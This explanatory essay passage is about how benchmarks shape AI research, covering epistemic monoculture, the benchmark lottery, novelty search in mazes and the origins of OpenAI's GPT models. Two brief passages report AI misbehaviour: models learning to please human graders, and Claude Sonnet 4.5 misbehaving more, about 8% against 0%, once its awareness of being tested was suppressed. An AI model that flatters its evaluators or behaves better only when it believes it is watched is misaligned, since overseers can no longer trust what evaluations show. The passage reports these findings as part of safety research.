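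New tasks deal with overfitting, and with leaked answers until the new answers leak too. But as ImageNet shows, if the new tasks are even slightly harder than the old ones, scores fall whether or not models have overfit. Telling overfitting apart from added difficulty requires running several old models on both sets of tasks. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts from its users for free, but can't control what they ask.

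None of these remedies help if the task was wrong from the start. Google DeepMind's researchers could have measured their sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error on private, newly written text and still not known whether the autoencoders were useful. A safety benchmark that mostly measures general capability has the same fault. The only way to find this fault is to compare the score with something closer to the goal, as the DeepMind team did when it tried using the autoencoders to detect harmful prompts.

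That comparison usually costs more than the benchmark did. For newer tests of professional work, OpenAI pays specialists to write private tasks and trained reviewers to grade the results as a whole. The reviewers can accept a good solution that nobody anticipated, which the tests in SWE-bench could not. But they are slower than software, and a model can learn to please them, as it can other human judges.

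## How measurable targets change what gets studied

Researchers can neglect important questions even when every score is accurate. Machine learning papers often used to include a *learning curve*, a graph of a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, report that tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. Suppose method A reaches 90% accuracy with 1,000 examples and 92% with a million, while method B reaches 70% and then 95%. A table of final accuracy correctly ranks B first. But a hospital with only 1,000 labelled scans would get much better results from A, and researchers who work on methods like A have only the lower score to report in the table.

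### How scored work attracts money and people

Koch and Peterson's history of AI research describes several pressures that reinforce one another.

1. Funders can see what they are paying for. In 1985, Allen Sears of DARPA had only a small budget for speech recognition, and he proposed competitions that would let the agency measure its return straight away.
2. Reviewers have an easy way to choose between papers. At the main machine learning conferences, a record score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as the usual requirement for acceptance, though it didn't guarantee a place.
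3. Researchers who need publications take the safest route, which is to start from the current best method and improve it slightly. Companies have similar reasons for caution. A scientist at Apple said that with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" an improvement, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.
4. The people who do well under this system build the next benchmarks. An earlier study by Koch and other colleagues found that companies and elite universities produced most of the benchmarks that the field used.

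AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview with Koch about that earlier study, includes graphs of how much each research community concentrated on a few datasets. The graphs use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and close to 1 if nearly all papers use the same one.

A research area can lose people without anyone deciding to abandon it. Suppose two areas start with 100 researchers each, 10% of each group leave every year, and 15 of the 20 new posts each year go to the area where progress can be scored. After ten years, that area has about 133 researchers and the other about 67. The smaller group then has fewer people to supervise students, review papers or devise a test that would make its questions measurable.

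Funding without scores had problems too. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of language processing, remember "patient money" from DARPA that came with no required results. According to Koch and Peterson, some DARPA programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged it by how nervous the speakers looked. Edward Feigenbaum, who received DARPA funding, recalled complaints that it helped to be a student of one of a few famous professors. Scored contests at least gave unknown teams a chance to compete.

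### An epistemic monoculture

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks helped turn AI research into an *epistemic monoculture*, a field that relies on one approach and one standard of success. The approach is deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and the standard is accuracy. They borrow the term from farming, where growing a single crop can be very productive but reduces variety.

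Koch and Peterson's evidence comes from 45 interviews, archives, and about 90,000 papers that 14 leading conferences published between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords related to five approaches and estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on the others stayed flat. They say the other approaches "effectively faded away" because the field was growing so quickly. For example, if one approach stays at 200 papers a year while the field grows from 2,000 to 8,000, its share falls from 10% to 2.5%.

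The counts are good evidence that research narrowed, but weaker evidence that benchmarks caused it. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and other methods couldn't make the same use of graphics processors and huge datasets. Many researchers would have switched to such a successful method even if their careers hadn't depended on a score. Koch and Peterson include these causes in their account, along with heavy spending by Google and Facebook. It's hard to say how much benchmarks contributed, because there is no similar field without them to compare.

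During roughly the first 25 years that benchmarks were influential, several families of methods flourished alongside one another. DARPA's first speech contest, in 1987, even helped hidden Markov models, an unfashionable method that uses statistics to find the most probable sequence of words. Linguists had dismissed these models as "dumb engineering", but one of them narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, and the same approach won decisively the following year.

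Koch and Peterson attribute the earlier variety partly to the use of standards besides accuracy. Reviewers and theorists also valued methods that were simple or needed little data, and no method was far ahead on accuracy. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, adds that large neural networks are hard to understand, which makes it harder to judge them by anything except their scores. So benchmarks are probably most likely to narrow a field when researchers have stopped using other standards.

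Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thought that a preference for theory could narrow research too. In 2017, two researchers compared deep learning to alchemy because so little was understood about why it worked. LeCun replied that sticking to methods with a good theory while ignoring others that work better is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Critics of benchmarks could make the same objection to studying only problems that can be scored.

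Koch and Peterson write that the field's most dramatic progress came after outsiders began setting its agenda, and largely because of that. They don't claim that the field would have done better without its monoculture. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking. These views are compatible with losses elsewhere. The 2025 review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks* lists some problems that Koch attributes to the emphasis on scale, including privacy violations and high energy use, which accuracy scores don't measure.

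### Choosing the tasks, or choosing ideas

The choice of tasks in a benchmark influences which methods look promising. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 language models using their scores on only some of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six different models came first in at least one of them. Almost 60 of the 70 choices gave different rankings of the top three.

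Averaging scores across tasks also favours all-rounders. A model that scores 95 on one task and 60 on the other seven averages about 64. It ranks below a model that scores 70 on everything, even though it is the better choice for a user who needs only that one task.

Many of the models were variations on the same design, so some may have been close enough for small differences to change their ranking. The experiment also couldn't show that anyone gave up a good method because it ranked badly. Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress researchers could have made by putting the same effort into a different class of models, but nobody can test this on a whole field.

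In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that the unit of value in machine learning should be ideas about how learning systems work, instead of benchmark scores or theorems. One example is the idea that a language model stays closer to a topic when the prompt is longer. The idea predicts a *signature*, a pattern researchers should be able to see in real models. Here, the model's text should become more similar in meaning to the prompt as the prompt gets longer. A *tailored experiment* looks for this pattern in three freely available models, using prompts of 10 to 200 words or word fragments. It also tests an older kind of network that shouldn't show the pattern. If similarity stays flat or falls in the language models, the idea is wrong.

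The example is hypothetical, and Diaz-Rodriguez has no new data on how often reviewers reject such work. The paper also discusses three well-known results, including *mixup*, a technique that trains a network on blends of two examples. These results show that the approach can work, but researchers managed to publish them under the existing system.

The proposal keeps measurement but changes what researchers measure. They still have to state in advance what they expect to see, so each tailored experiment is a measurable project. Small groups would benefit most, because they could test an idea on a modest model without beating a large company's score. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges that researchers might unconsciously design a test to confirm a story they like, and recommends including cases where the pattern should be absent. Those cases also need care, because the older network's text might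 drift off topic simply because its output is poor.

### Searching for novelty in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it. In their field, evolutionary computation, software normally selects the candidates closest to the objective, copies them with random changes, and repeats. But the candidates that would eventually lead to the objective may not resemble it, in which case the software discards them.

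Their test was a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot using its sensors, which don't cover the whole maze. Objective search favours networks that reduce the robot's straight-line distance to the goal. This works badly if there is a dead end right next to the goal, because the robot has to move away from the goal to get out.

*Novelty search* ignores the distance to the goal and works like this:

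1. Create a group of networks with random connections.
2. Let each network steer the robot for a fixed time, and record where the robot ends up.
3. Compare that position with the positions that other networks in the group reached, and with an archive of unusual positions from earlier rounds.
4. Give the network a novelty score, which is its average distance from the $k$ most similar results:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i).$$

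5. Add the most unusual positions to the archive, copy the networks with the highest novelty scores, and change the copies at random.
6. Repeat until a robot happens to reach the goal.

Here $x$ is the robot's final position, $\mu_i$ is one of the $k$ nearest other positions, and $d$ is the distance between them. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), which uses the same kind of maze, sets $k$ to 15. With $k = 3$ for simplicity, a robot in a crowded dead end might be 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours, for a novelty score of 2. A robot in an empty corner might be 20, 25 and 30 units from its neighbours, for a score of 25. Novelty search keeps the second robot even if it is much further from the goal.

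In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, objective search almost always failed and novelty search nearly always succeeded. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a later test by other researchers on two even harder mazes, with 100 runs of each method. The test also included *surprise search*, which rewards behaviour that differs from what the software would predict from earlier rounds.

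| Method | Very hard maze solved | Hardest maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Objective search | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Novelty search | 85 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Surprise search | 99 of 100 | 67 of 100 |

Random search also failed in all 100 runs of the hardest maze, so dropping the objective wasn't enough to solve it. Novelty search still gives every network a score and selects the highest-scoring ones. It succeeds because that score keeps pushing the robots into parts of the maze they haven't reached.

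### How far the maze supports a claim about science

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley extend the argument to ambitious goals in general, suggesting that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a score based on it helps a searcher choose a direction. They also tested novelty search on randomly generated problems, and point out that natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art have no single fixed goal.

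Stanley gives another example from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. One line of pictures eventually led to an image of a skull. When researchers had a program try to evolve the same image by selecting for pictures that resembled it, the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. The earlier pictures that led people to the skull didn't look like skulls, so selecting for resemblance gave them no advantage.

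The mazes are weaker evidence about science than the run counts might suggest. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that the mazes are deceptive by design, with dead ends chosen to trap a search that follows the objective. The mazes show that an objective can mislead a search, but not how often this happens in research.

A maze is also small. If researchers divide it into a 20-by-20 grid, a robot can end up in only 400 places, and novelty search can visit a large share of them. A research project has many more features. Ten features with 20 possible values each would give about 10 trillion combinations, almost all of them useless. Someone also has to decide which differences count as novel. Novelty search would probably have done much worse in the maze if it had rewarded an unusual number of left turns instead of an unusual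 final position.

Attempts also take little time in a simulation. Even on an easier maze, novelty search took roughly 35,000 trials to settle on a solution. A research team that spent two weeks on each attempt would need more than 1,300 years to make that many.

Objective search might also have worked with a better measure. Scoring the robot by the length of the shortest route through the maze would have led it out of the dead end, but calculating that length requires a map. Lehman and Stanley could reply that scientists with an ambitious goal don't have a map either. That is a good reply for a goal such as general intelligence, where nobody knows the intermediate steps. It applies less well to predicting protein structures. That goal was also ambitious, but researchers could score partial progress in a regular contest, and they eventually succeeded.

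The maze example is therefore a reason to keep some work that looks unpromising by the current score. It doesn't show how much of that work a laboratory should keep, or which of it might prove useful.

### Breakthroughs or incremental progress

Google DeepMind's interpretability team asks researchers to explain how their work would help AGI go well, and usually to test it on a proxy task. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that such reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety had settled for small improvements, but later clarified that he mainly meant other parts of the field.

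Rohin Shah objected that many people sincerely believe incremental work can substantially reduce the risk, and don't think researchers have to understand intelligence from first principles to avoid disaster. He thought the vast majority of progress is incremental, so people who think such work can succeed should generally favour it. Nanda agreed. He didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, and thought searching for a completely new approach might reduce the risk even more or might waste a lot of time.

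Suppose, using invented numbers, that incremental work would reliably lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a breakthrough would lower it by 40. Open-ended research with a 1% chance of producing the breakthrough would lower the risk by 0.4 points on average. With a 10% chance, the average would be 4 points. Ngo and Shah could agree about everything else and still disagree about that chance, which nobody knows how to measure. Ngo also doubts that small improvements would be enough, and if that is correct, the 2-point figure is too high.

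Another commenter asked whether curiosity had caused the problem by driving progress in AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside for more "legible metrics" when deep learning took over. He admitted that it was easy to fit such a story to the past, and suggested checking whether people had avoided deep learning because it explained so little. Koch and Peterson's history gives him some support, since linguists had looked down on an earlier statistical method for much the same reason. But Koch and Peterson attribute the unpopularity of neural networks in the early 2000s largely to how hard they were to train.

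The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research sometimes leads to breakthroughs that focused work would miss, and wants part of the field to do it. But the team thinks the field already does too much of it relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most. Koch and Peterson's complaint sounds like the opposite, but both could be right, because the team is talking mainly about interpretability, where researchers have often followed their curiosity, and Koch and Peterson are describing AI research as a whole. Neither view is much help in deciding how researchers in other areas of safety should divide their time. The team's view is also an impression, and the team admits that the balance is hard to judge.

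Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, follows his curiosity first. His team takes an interesting question, such as what a model's assistant persona is, and tries many techniques until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before then, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

Lindsey's team ended its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested with a check of this kind. Suppressing that awareness raised the model's measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploratory work, and doesn't expect that most researchers could as safely relax the safeguards DeepMind's team uses, such as time limits.

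### Where OpenAI's language models came from

OpenAI's language models are a useful test of these arguments because they became much more important than the company's original projects and were part of the reason it closed its robotics team. The 2016 plan included an agent that could carry out complex instructions and ask for clarification, but the research that led to GPT started with something much simpler.

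When Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever wrote *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), using the internal activity of a network trained on unlabeled text to classify sentences usually gave worse benchmark results than training a network directly on the task. They suspected that the networks trained on unlabeled text were too small and had learned from the wrong kind of text, such as novels when the benchmark used product reviews.

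To find out, they trained a network to predict the next byte (usually one character) in 82 million Amazon reviews, which took about a month on four graphics processors. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's activity to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on a standard benchmark, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to beat all earlier results.

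The best-known discovery came when the researchers investigated why the classifier worked so well with few examples. They found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained the network to recognise sentiment. On another set of film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly reviews with the corresponding sentiment.

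The project began with a hypothesis and a score, and the surprise came from following up a good result. In the DeepMind team's terms, it was closer to a focused project that became exploratory than to research driven purely by curiosity. But its results were much less impressive outside film and product reviews. On a large set of business reviews, the method scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases. It also did badly at judging how similar two sentences were in meaning. A manager who insisted on beating simple methods across a wide range of tasks might have ended the work at that point.

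OpenAI instead built on it. In 2018, a team that again included Radford and Sutskever published the first GPT model, which learned to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books. The team then fine-tuned the model for individual tasks and tested it on 12 benchmark datasets, where it beat the best previous results on nine. These scores gave OpenAI good evidence that one method could help with many language tasks.

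The GPT result also suggests that the mismatch between books and reviews mattered less than Radford and colleagues had thought, since the new model learned from books and still did well on very different texts. But the team had also switched to a newer kind of network and adjusted the whole model for each task, so it's hard to say which change explains the result.

Benchmarks helped at both stages, which counts against the idea that researchers should abandon objectives. But Lehman and Stanley's point about stepping stones fits this history well. A network that sorts film reviews doesn't look much like an assistant that follows instructions, and the 2017 network would probably have scored close to zero on a test of following instructions. OpenAI had reserved some capacity for fundamental research with no specific task, hoping for this sort of result. Neither publication says whether the work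 came out of that reserve. This is also only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. A fair test would include all the exploratory projects that OpenAI started at the time and later dropped.

### Dividing the effort

Most of the people in this dispute want some of each kind of work, and a simple model helps to explain why. Let $x$ be the share of a laboratory's effort that goes to scored projects, and assume that both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so that their total value is

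$$V = a\sqrt{x} + b\sqrt{1-x}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ describe how productive scored and open-ended work are. The best share of scored work is the one where moving a little more effort in either direction gains nothing, which gives

$$x = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

If scored work is three times as productive, the laboratory should put 90% of its effort into scored work and 10% into open-ended work. The exact figures depend on the square roots, and no laboratory knows its own $a$ and $b$. But as long as the first few open-ended projects are more valuable than the hundredth scored one, the laboratory should do some open-ended work.

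A laboratory that wants to protect open-ended work can set aside a specific share for it and publish the figure, which OpenAI didn't do in 2016. Managers would then find it harder to move people to a scored project whenever it needs more staff.

Individual researchers can mix open-ended and focused work. The DeepMind team often recommends choosing a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days, and then deciding whether to change the task, especially for people early in their careers, because open-ended work depends more on judgement about what is promising. Someone who has explored several directions without confirming anything interesting should consider a more focused project for a while. Researchers with a good record of discoveries, like Lindsey's team, can reasonably explore more freely and leave the objective test until the end.

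Conferences could also reward more than one kind of score. If reviewers asked for learning curves again, a paper could show that its method needs very little data, even if the method came second on final accuracy. Reviewers could accept a small experiment that tests a clear prediction, as Diaz-Rodriguez proposes, without also requiring a record score on a popular benchmark.

Funders need a different way to judge exploratory work, since most of it will fail. If each of ten projects independently has a 10% chance of an important result, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A funder who reviews the projects one at a time will usually see nine or ten failures and may decide that the money was wasted. If researchers expect that verdict, they will propose safer projects. It makes more sense to judge the ten projects together, and to ask whether each failed idea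 was worth trying and whether the researchers stopped at a sensible point.
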